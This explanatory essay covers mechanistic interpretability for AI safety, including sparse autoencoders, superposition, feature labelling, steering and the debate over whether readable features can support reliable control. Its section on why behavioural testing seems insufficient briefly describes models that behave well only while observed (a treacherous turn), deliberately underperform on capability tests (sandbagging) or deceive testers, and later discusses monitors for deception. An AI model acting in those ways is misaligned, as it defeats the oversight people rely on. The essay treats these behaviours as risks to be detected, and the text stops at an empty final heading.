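# Mechanistic interpretability for AI safety: from readable features to reliable control of behaviour

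## Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs are good. The research is needed because nobody writes the resulting computation, and the network can be useful without anyone understanding it. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand how a network reaches its decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

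Since 2023, much of the field's work has focused on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks a large network's internal state into parts, called features, that people can often name. In one commercial language model, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to errors in computer code. These findings raise the hope that a developer could make a model safer by finding the feature behind an unsafe behaviour and turning it off. How well this works depends on what a feature is and on how turning it up or down affects the rest of the network.

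### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. It helps to think of an activation h with d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, because most of what follows is geometry.

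The most useful activation to study is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream starts as a fixed vector for the token. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream as its input and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An experimenter can add a vector to the stream in the same way a layer does, and every later layer then receives it as part of its input.

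The individual numbers in the stream mean little, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would change the number in every slot without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons are the units inside a layer that each pass a weighted sum through a nonlinear function. They are more plausible as natural units because the function acts on each neuron separately. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected a random sample of 50 neurons and found that they typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts. A developer who switched off such a neuron to stop one behaviour would disturb all the others that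 it serves.

### Directions and superposition

Directions in activation space may be better units for understanding a network than single neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in this space, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. A text that expresses concept A with strength x and concept B with strength y would then give an activation containing xA + yB. Early support came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language models used to represent words. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

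A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. On the superposition hypothesis, the network fits in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap a little. The overlaps can stay small because high-dimensional spaces hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles. But even small overlaps cause interference. When one concept is active, every concept whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too (or slightly negatively active, if the overlap is negative).

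Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do this. They made up inputs x, lists of n numbers in which each number stands for one concept. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then recover it:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a grid of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With five concepts, two dimensions and inputs that were rarely zero, the network kept the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five concepts were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

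In a version of the network without the ReLU, storing more concepts than there were dimensions never helped, because every overlap adds to the error. With a ReLU at the end, an overlap that only pushes other readings below zero causes no error as long as one concept is active at a time, and a negative offset in b lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too. Errors occur when two overlapping concepts are active together. If concepts are sparse, that is rare, and the benefit of the extra capacity outweighs the occasional mistake. Elhage and Hume's team added that it was very unclear what to generalise from these toy networks to real ones, and the hypothesis is still in dispute for real models.

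### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Recovering that list from the activations alone is called dictionary learning. An SAE does this approximately, using little enough compute to be practical for large models.

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it takes in. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list z, with one number for each hidden unit:

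z = ReLU(W_e h + b)

Each row of the weight grid W_e belongs to one unit. The encoder multiplies the row into h, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Unit i is active on a token when z_i is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

h' = W_d z + b'

Column i of W_d, written d_i, is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation h' is therefore a constant b' plus the sum of z_i times d_i over the few active units. A feature is a unit together with its direction, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. A feature is distinct from the concept people take it to stand for, such as refusal or Paris, and may track that concept closely, loosely, or only in some kinds of text.

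To train the SAE, researchers run the large model over a great deal of text, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust W_e, W_d, b and b' to make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖h − h'‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The squared error ‖h − h'‖² measures how far the reconstruction h' is from h. The sum is a sparsity penalty to which every active unit adds, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Without the penalty, a network this wide could copy its input through, which would explain nothing. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖ because the SAE could otherwise bring the penalty close to zero without changing its output, by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every d_i to match. The reconstruction error, e = h − h', is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

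Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway up Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most of the features they checked in the smallest SAE did not correspond closely to any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

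The penalty in this loss increases with the size of each z_i as well as with the number of active units, so training pushes all the strengths down and the SAE systematically underestimates them. Two later designs avoid this. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest units for each token and sets the others to zero, with no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through unchanged, and the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their sizes.

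None of these losses rewards a feature for being readable or for affecting what the model does next. Researchers minimise error and rely on meaningful features emerging as a result. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a unit for every possible direction, without revealing anything about the model's structure. People therefore have to examine an actual SAE's features after training to judge whether they mean something.

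### How a feature gets its label

To interpret a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the value of z_i at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If nearly all of them concern the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature gets the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the labels. In a typical example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they showed the labelling model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

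Another model then scores the label by using it to predict when the feature activates. In simulation scoring, the scorer is given the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Detection scoring is easier, since the scorer only has to sort whole snippets into those that activate the feature and those that do not. In fuzzing, the scorer is given snippets with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

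A feature's label depends on which texts the labelling model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed the model only the top-activating passages, it wrote specific labels that fitted those passages but often missed the rest of what the feature responds to. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths could instead produce labels too broad to be informative. An overly broad label can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on it, although the unit does not fire on most uses of the word. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the top examples alone make the feature look more specific than it is.

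The scores can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features in two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying the text source, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the labels and the labels' wording. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly steady across text sources, but the scores of individual features varied a lot. On simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Some variation between text sources may be legitimate, since a feature can be specific to computer code, for example, but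 this can't explain variation between random draws from the same source. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a developer can trust the label of a particular feature they want to act on.

Even a perfectly accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature fires, whereas control depends on what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. To catch such cases, they proposed intervention scoring, which strengthens a feature while the model writes and measures how much easier the label becomes to guess from the resulting text. They compare features only at equal intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any feature's effect trivially easy to describe.

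### Steering, clamping and ablation

An intervention of this sort changes the activation partway through the computation and lets the later layers carry on from the altered value. The simplest is steering, which adds a multiple α of some direction v:

h → h + αv

The direction can be a feature's d_i or can come from somewhere else entirely. Clamping is particular to SAEs. It holds feature i at a chosen value c, whatever value the text would have given it. The experimenter encodes h, replaces z_i by c, decodes the altered list, and adds back the reconstruction error e. Since h is exactly h' + e, all the other terms cancel and the whole procedure comes down to

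h → h + (c − z_i) d_i

Clamping is thus steering along the feature's own direction, by an amount that varies from token to token. Ablation removes a feature to see what changes. Setting the feature to zero gives h − z_i d_i, while setting it to its average value m_i gives h + (m_i − z_i) d_i, a gentler change if the feature is normally on. Unlike steering, which adds the same vector at every token, ablating to zero has no effect on tokens where the feature was already zero.

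Adding the error e back ensures that the clamp is the only change to the activation. An SAE's reconstruction is an imperfect copy, and using it in place of the original makes the model worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Without e, an experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the clamp from this general damage. But e also contains any part of a concept that the SAE failed to capture, so some of the concept can still affect the model when its feature is clamped to zero.

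Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position and measured c in multiples of the highest value the feature had reached on the SAE's training text. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. They found that interesting results usually required values outside the feature's natural range, typically between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and that values around 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A negative clamp subtracts a multiple of d_i, so it is possible even though the encoder never outputs a negative number. They suspected that large values were necessary because related features normally fire together and the clamp changes only one. Grindrod calls steering a somewhat artificial exercise for this reason.

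These experiments show that changing a feature causes the output to change in a way that fits the feature's label. For reliable control, the intended change also has to hold across many inputs, its side effects have to be small and known, and the method has to work at least as well as methods that take less effort.

### Probes and difference-in-means vectors

With an SAE, researchers first find features and then work out what each one represents. Other methods, which take less compute, start with a concept and look for a matching direction in the model's activations. These methods require examples with and without the concept.

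A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. In its most common form it computes

p = σ(w·h + β)

where w·h is the dot product of the activation with a list of learned weights, β is a learned offset, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the concept is present. Training fits w and β to the labelled examples. The same device works on a single feature, with z_i in place of h, and Gao and colleagues used it this way on 61 classification tasks to check whether a dictionary contained a good feature for concepts they expected to find.

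The difference-in-means vector needs no training at all. It is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Researchers can steer with it by adding αv, exactly as with a feature's direction.

Probes and difference-in-means vectors both depend on someone naming the right concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers tested it for a linear representation of which squares held black and white pieces, but the model represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. An SAE doesn't need concepts named in advance, and once trained it supplies millions of candidate directions without a new set of examples for each. This is its main advantage over the other two methods. It matters most when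 nobody knows what to look for, and less when the concept is already known, as refusal is.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. If every example of a concept in the training set happens to be long, w may pick out length instead. Even if the direction does track the concept, later layers may not use it, and steering along it would then have no effect.

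### Three directions in a plane

All of these interventions add a vector to the activation, and superposition means that no vector affects only one concept. The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions. Let A, B and C be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that their tips form an equilateral triangle. Elhage and Hume's team identify this as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse concepts. The dot product of any two of the vectors is −0.5.

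A later layer can read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. When only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is A itself, and the readouts are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero and leaves A's unchanged, so superposition causes no error here.

Adding α times B changes the readout of any direction by α times that direction's dot product with B. Steering by +2 along B therefore raises the readout of B by 2 and lowers the readouts of A and C by 1 each.

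| Activation | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A + 2B | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| A − 2B | 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

B now stands at 1.5, as intended, but the push has also reduced A to 0. This loss is an off-target effect, an unintended change caused by the intervention. A gentler push would still have weakened A, because the first 0.5 along B only cancels B's initial −0.5, and by then A has already lost a quarter of its strength.

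Suppressing a feature works no better. Clamping B to −2 to make sure it stays off gives the bottom row of the table. The ReLU had already set B to zero, so the clamp gains nothing, but it doubles A and activates C, which had no connection with the text, at 0.5.

The same geometry affects a difference-in-means vector, but the effect depends on the examples used. If the texts without concept A contain nothing relevant, the vector is A. If they contain B at strength 1, the vector is A − B, and adding it once raises the readout of A by 1.5 and lowers that of B by the same amount, so the choice of contrast examples has made a vector meant to promote A also suppress B.

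Two dimensions exaggerate the effect. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are much closer to a right angle, so a push along one barely changes the readout of any single neighbour. But steering uses large pushes, and each direction has many neighbours. A push of ten units along one direction shifts the readout of another by half a unit even if their dot product is only 0.05. In the toy networks, superposition works because overlapping concepts rarely occur together and because the ReLUs and offsets filter out the small interference that remains. If real models rely on the same arrangement, clamping a feature at ten times its maximum at every token puts its concept alongside all the others at a strength that did not occur in training, when those filters were learned.

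## The argument that readable features make AI safer

The hope of making networks safer by reading their parts began with image classifiers, before researchers used SAEs on language models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of a neural network, weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They worked without SAEs, so they used "feature" to mean any meaningful direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron.

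Their best-supported example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. When the researchers generated images to make one of these neurons fire strongly, the images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one of the neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. From the weights, they could see how the network assembles a curve from the lines and simpler curves that earlier layers detect. They then set those weights by hand, following only their explanation, and the resulting circuit behaved much like the original. An experiment can refute such an explanation, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

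Polysemantic neurons limited the method. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can study separately.

In *Interpretability*, a research prompt written for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021, Olah argued that understanding neural networks could make AI safer by letting auditors check them for faults. Programmers find many faults by reading code as well as by running it, and auditors could review a network in the same way if researchers could turn its weights into algorithms that people understand. He pointed to an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, which had found neurons for pregnancy, mental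 health and other sensitive attributes that most work on bias did not cover. He added that polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, makes auditing harder. A "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron is evidence of bias, but a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron is much harder to interpret.

SAEs seemed to remove this obstacle. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic broke down the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into 4,096 features. They considered a decomposition useful if people can say when each feature is active and what changing it does to later layers, if those two descriptions agree, and if the features account for much of what the layer does. With such a decomposition, researchers could watch for a particular feature and alter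 it to change behaviour predictably. In its announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic said it hoped to monitor and steer models "from the inside", and described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known statement of the case, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, one very likely to find tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that users could exploit, and other faults. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

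### Why testing behaviour seemed insufficient

Developers already test models by giving them prompts and examining the answers. Olah accepted that this works for problems that someone can anticipate or easily observe, but it gives much less protection against problems that nobody thought to test for. Testing can miss even an anticipated problem if the model behaves well on the inputs used in training but fails on others. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well under observation so that it will be released. Amodei compared behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

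Another difficulty is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Amodei observed that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying it. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah wrote that for safety, people want to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate them, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance over a given range of inputs. No finite set of tests can establish that a model will never do something. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might, because researchers could check each feature instead of each input, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

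Amodei also argued that examining a model's internals would provide a check independent of its training, like an exam whose questions the student has never seen. Such a check would be useful because training on examples of good and bad behaviour may teach a model to look safe without making it safe. He therefore advised against training production models directly on the output of interpretability tools, and against using that output too often to adjust a single training run, since either would gradually destroy the check's independence.

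These arguments make a good case against relying on behaviour alone, but they don't show that SAEs avoid the same weaknesses. Researchers choose the text they train an SAE on, just as testers choose their prompts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations have them. So a developer who doesn't know what to look for may also fail to collect the text needed to find it.

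### Six premises

Spelled out in full, the case for making a model safe by finding features and changing them needs six things to be true:

1. Networks use features. They represent concepts as directions, and later layers compute with those directions.
2. A dictionary recovers these features nearly completely.
3. A feature's label says what the feature does.
4. Changing a feature changes behaviour as the label predicts, and changes little else.
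5. This works better than cheaper methods.
6. It holds on new inputs, and in models that can tell when someone is testing them.

No single proponent argued for the whole list in this form. The list is useful because different experiments test different premises, and support for one is easy to mistake for support for all of them.

Researchers can test whether networks use features by studying small networks where they know the right answer, and by checking whether separately trained networks develop the same features. Bricken and colleagues found many features that recurred across networks, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but they declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions from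 the strong claim that they represent all concepts this way. The success of probes and steering supports the weak claim, but researchers have found models for which the strong claim is false. Controlling one behaviour requires only the weak claim, as long as the network represents the relevant concept as a direction.

To judge how completely an SAE captures a model's concepts, researchers can look at the size of the reconstruction error, the damage from replacing real activations with the SAE's copy, and whether larger dictionaries keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. Amodei put the number of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the features cover at most about 3% of the concepts, and nearer 1% after excluding those that never fired when Templeton's team checked them.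 In work cited by Sharkey and colleagues, a linear function of the activation predicted much of the reconstruction error, so SAEs may systematically miss some kinds of content.

A label should predict when its feature fires on texts the labeller never saw, and how changing the feature affects the output. A plausible label is weak evidence by itself, because people can often find a convincing theme in the top examples even for an arbitrary direction. In an experiment on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a feature after its strongest examples, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, gives a false sense of security.

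Evidence about control has to come from testing interventions on many inputs and measuring everything else that might have changed. Golden Gate Claude, the version of the model in which Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, gives evidence of the intended effect but does not rule out others. To show that SAEs have an advantage over methods that take less compute, researchers need to compare them with prompting, further training and simpler vectors on tasks that were not chosen to favour SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues call fair comparison with other methods the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and report that tools had not proved consistently useful when researchers made such comparisons.

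The last premise is the hardest to test. Researchers can try unfamiliar or adversarial prompts, or plant a hidden problem in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. But a planted problem may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. If a model hides a problem that nobody planted, researchers have no independent record of the problem to check the method against.

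### Reading and writing

Many proposed uses of features need only some of these premises. Reading means finding out what a model represents, and writing means changing what it does. A feature that is good for reading can still be poor for writing.

| Use | Kind | What it requires of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a deployed model for a known warning sign | Reading | A feature that fires reliably when the sign is present |
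| Auditing a model for unknown problems | Reading | Wide coverage, and labels good enough to suggest where to look |
| Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Reading | A nearly complete dictionary, with at least basic labels |
| Steering a model away from a behaviour | Writing | A feature that causes the behaviour and has few off-target effects |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Writing | Features that together capture that knowledge and little else |

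Sharkey and colleagues argue that shallow descriptions may be enough for some kinds of reading. It may be difficult to tell a feature that recognises deception in a text from one that makes the model deceive. A monitor that flags both will still catch the second kind, though it will raise some false alarms. But a developer who clamps the recognition feature by mistake may make the model worse at recognising deception and leave the model's own behaviour unchanged. Another proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, needs no labels because it raises an alert whenever a model produces an output by an unusual internal route, whatever that route means. It does need a reliable way to tell routes apart, and SAEs identify active features rather than the mechanisms that connect them.

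Readable features can also be used to show that something is absent from a model, but this is far more demanding. To conclude from a dictionary that a model contains no knowledge of how to build biological weapons, an auditor has to be confident that the dictionary includes every relevant feature, since one missing feature is enough to make the conclusion false. A monitor is unaffected by missing features as long as the feature being watched still works.

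The central proposal in Amodei's essay is mostly about reading features. He compares the process to a doctor using a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribing a drug, and scanning again to follow the treatment. The scan is interpretability and the drug is ordinary training. Amodei also describes changing features, which he says is almost like zapping a precise part of a brain, but his plan could succeed even if nobody ever clamped a feature in a deployed model. Sharkey and colleagues also see detection as the more promising use of interpretability. They note that most of machine learning already works on controlling behaviour, while perhaps no other field tries to understand the mechanisms behind it.

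Reading features still requires some intervention, because a correlation does not show that the model uses a feature. It also has to be compared with methods that need fewer resources, such as linear probes, which can also detect a known concept.

### The objection from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is wrong to start from a network's individual parts. A large network is a complex system, with weak nonlinear connections between a huge number of parts, and scientists rarely explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules. People often can't explain even their own choice of parking space, and few psychologists would explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

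They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model probably didn't need to be so big. Much of its complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation will leave those cases out. This omission is especially serious for safety, because risks often arise in unusual cases.

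The size argument is a stronger objection to understanding a whole model at once than to partial explanations, which are enough for many uses of readable features. A dictionary of 34 million features with a ten-word label for each would take up about two gigabytes of text. An auditor could search it, even though nobody could remember it all. Sharkey and colleagues think that describing the parts that are active in worrying situations might be enough for an audit. Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance improves the chances of finding a problem.

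The point about unusual cases still holds despite this reply. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which circuits that matched a model's average performance on a task were poor approximations on individual inputs. Such an explanation can help an auditor form hypotheses, but it can't support the claim that a model will never do something. Reliable control has the same problem, because an intervention also has to work on unusual inputs.

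Hendrycks and Hiscott say the field's record supports their view, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that Google DeepMind had recently given SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results. Other items on their list are weaker evidence. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a decision, and Sharkey and colleagues place such methods in a separate branch of interpretability. The record gives good reason to doubt that explanations generalise, but it can't show that explanation by parts is impossible in principle.

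The comparison with weather is also imperfect because a model, unlike the weather, may behave differently when it is observed. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering rather than relying on behaviour. This method starts from a concept such as honesty, finds the pattern of activity across many neurons that represents it, and then strengthens or weakens that pattern. The difference-in-means vector is a simple tool of this kind. Both sides therefore want to look inside the network, and both use directions in activation space. They disagree about whether it helps to explain the network in terms of millions of small parts before looking for the concept that matters.

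Olah starts with small parts because a search for a chosen concept can easily find something that only resembles it. For example, an image network may have a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes just before the layer that detects dog heads. A linear probe trained on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there, because the parts predict the whole so well. Olah accepts that higher-level theories are useful and expects researchers to build them, but he thinks the detailed theory is needed to show where they fail, just as the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses into a liquid. His argument is a good reason to be cautious about what a probe has found, but a weaker reason to expect SAEs to control models better, since a direction can steer a model effectively without being one of the network's natural units. Only experiments that compare the two approaches can show whether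 SAEs give better control.

### Holism about meaning

Holism about meaning, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, gives a different reason for doubt. Grindrod argues that language models fit this view. They place words in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Two models can give a word quite different coordinates and still capture the same meaning if its nearest neighbours are the same. If meaning depends on the whole network of relations, a list of separately labelled features looks like the wrong way to describe it.

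SAEs appear to support the opposite view, that meanings are made of parts, because an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together. The meaning of "king", for example, might be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not follow. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips will be identical, and the same strip can help rebuild many different words, but the strips are not parts of what the words mean.

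The features found in practice are also unlikely to be building blocks of meaning. Grindrod looked up the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick* in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues had published. Only four features contributed noticeably: one fires on forms of "grow", one on words ending in "-ing", one on words that predict "me" or "myself", and one on verbs that go with parts of the body. The "grow" feature accounts for most of the meaning, so the analysis has hardly broken the word down. Features in larger dictionaries can be even less basic. An SAE with spare capacity may replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares, because one active unit is sparser than two.

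Treating features as parts also raises an old puzzle, which Grindrod takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If colour is part of the meaning of "red", something should remain when colour is removed, but no possible meaning seems to fit. Features complicate the puzzle because they come in degrees. Clamping sets a feature to an arbitrary strength, but it is hard to say what "king" would mean with its royal feature at half strength.

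Grindrod concludes that features and holism are compatible. Features can join words in the network of meanings, as further items that are more or less similar to one another. This works only if features are countable. Between any two directions there is always a third, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many. Grindrod answers that the point halfway between a feature for salt and a feature for air conditioning probably means nothing. This appeal to intuition is less convincing for two features whose meanings are close.

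If he is right, holism is no objection to reading features, because a monitor needs a feature that fires reliably in the relevant situations, whether or not it is a basic unit of meaning. The case for writing to features is weaker. If a feature's meaning depends on its neighbours, a label written for that feature alone may leave out part of what it does, and there is less reason to expect a single feature to contain the whole of a concept such as deception. But holism is a theory of what meaning consists in, and it can't be used to predict how far the effects of changing one feature will spread. That depends on how later layers use the feature's direction, which researchers have to measure.

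## Theory and tests with known answers

Researchers have no complete list of the concepts inside a real language model to check an SAE's dictionary against. In a toy model, they choose the concepts and their directions, so they can count how many an SAE finds and check whether a feature that looks like a concept really tracks it.

A failure in a toy model is usually more informative than a success. If an SAE reconstructs simple data well but misses the concepts that generated the data, a low reconstruction error on real activations can't prove that it found the concepts there. A success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold, and real activations may not be the sparse sums of directions that SAEs assume. Neither result shows how often a large model will have the same problem, so researchers have to measure that on the large model itself.

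### When an SAE can find the true concepts

Suppose a token's activation is h = Dx, where the vector x holds the strength of each concept and the columns of the matrix D are the concepts' directions. An SAE receives only h and must recover both D and x. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when this is possible. In their model, concepts occur independently, and each is absent with probability S. Their SAE is simpler than those in use. It has no bias terms or sparsity penalty, and its decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix.

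They proved that the true directions give the lowest possible reconstruction error if overlapping concepts point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and Hume's team. But an SAE with the right directions can still compute the wrong strengths. Its features activate at z = ReLU(DᵀDx), so every overlap between two active concepts distorts these strengths.

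If three concepts lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, each reading loses half the combined strength of the other two. This leaves 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the last to zero. The SAE therefore detects only one of the token's three concepts, at less than half its strength. In another example, two concepts in opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and a third at right angles to both has strength 0.5. The SAE outputs 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the strongest concept gets a lower reading than one with half its strength.

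Even a perfect SAE encoder couldn't recover the original strengths, because the three directions in the plane add up to zero. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, produce exactly the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

This problem disappears as S approaches 1, because two concepts then almost never occur together and the ReLU removes the remaining interference, as in the toy networks. Cui and colleagues proved that in this limit the SAE recovers every strength exactly, and that with one feature per concept no other dictionary does as well. The theorem doesn't establish how close to 1 S must be in practice. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had an average of up to 300 active features per token, far from the limit in which concepts occur one at a time.

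The type of SAE matters too. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when the pressure towards sparsity is too weak, infinitely many dictionaries reach a low reconstruction error even though they don't contain the true concepts. In its synthetic tests, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs consistently failed in this way, while a TopK SAE limited to 32 active features found every concept.

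### A test with 3,200 concepts

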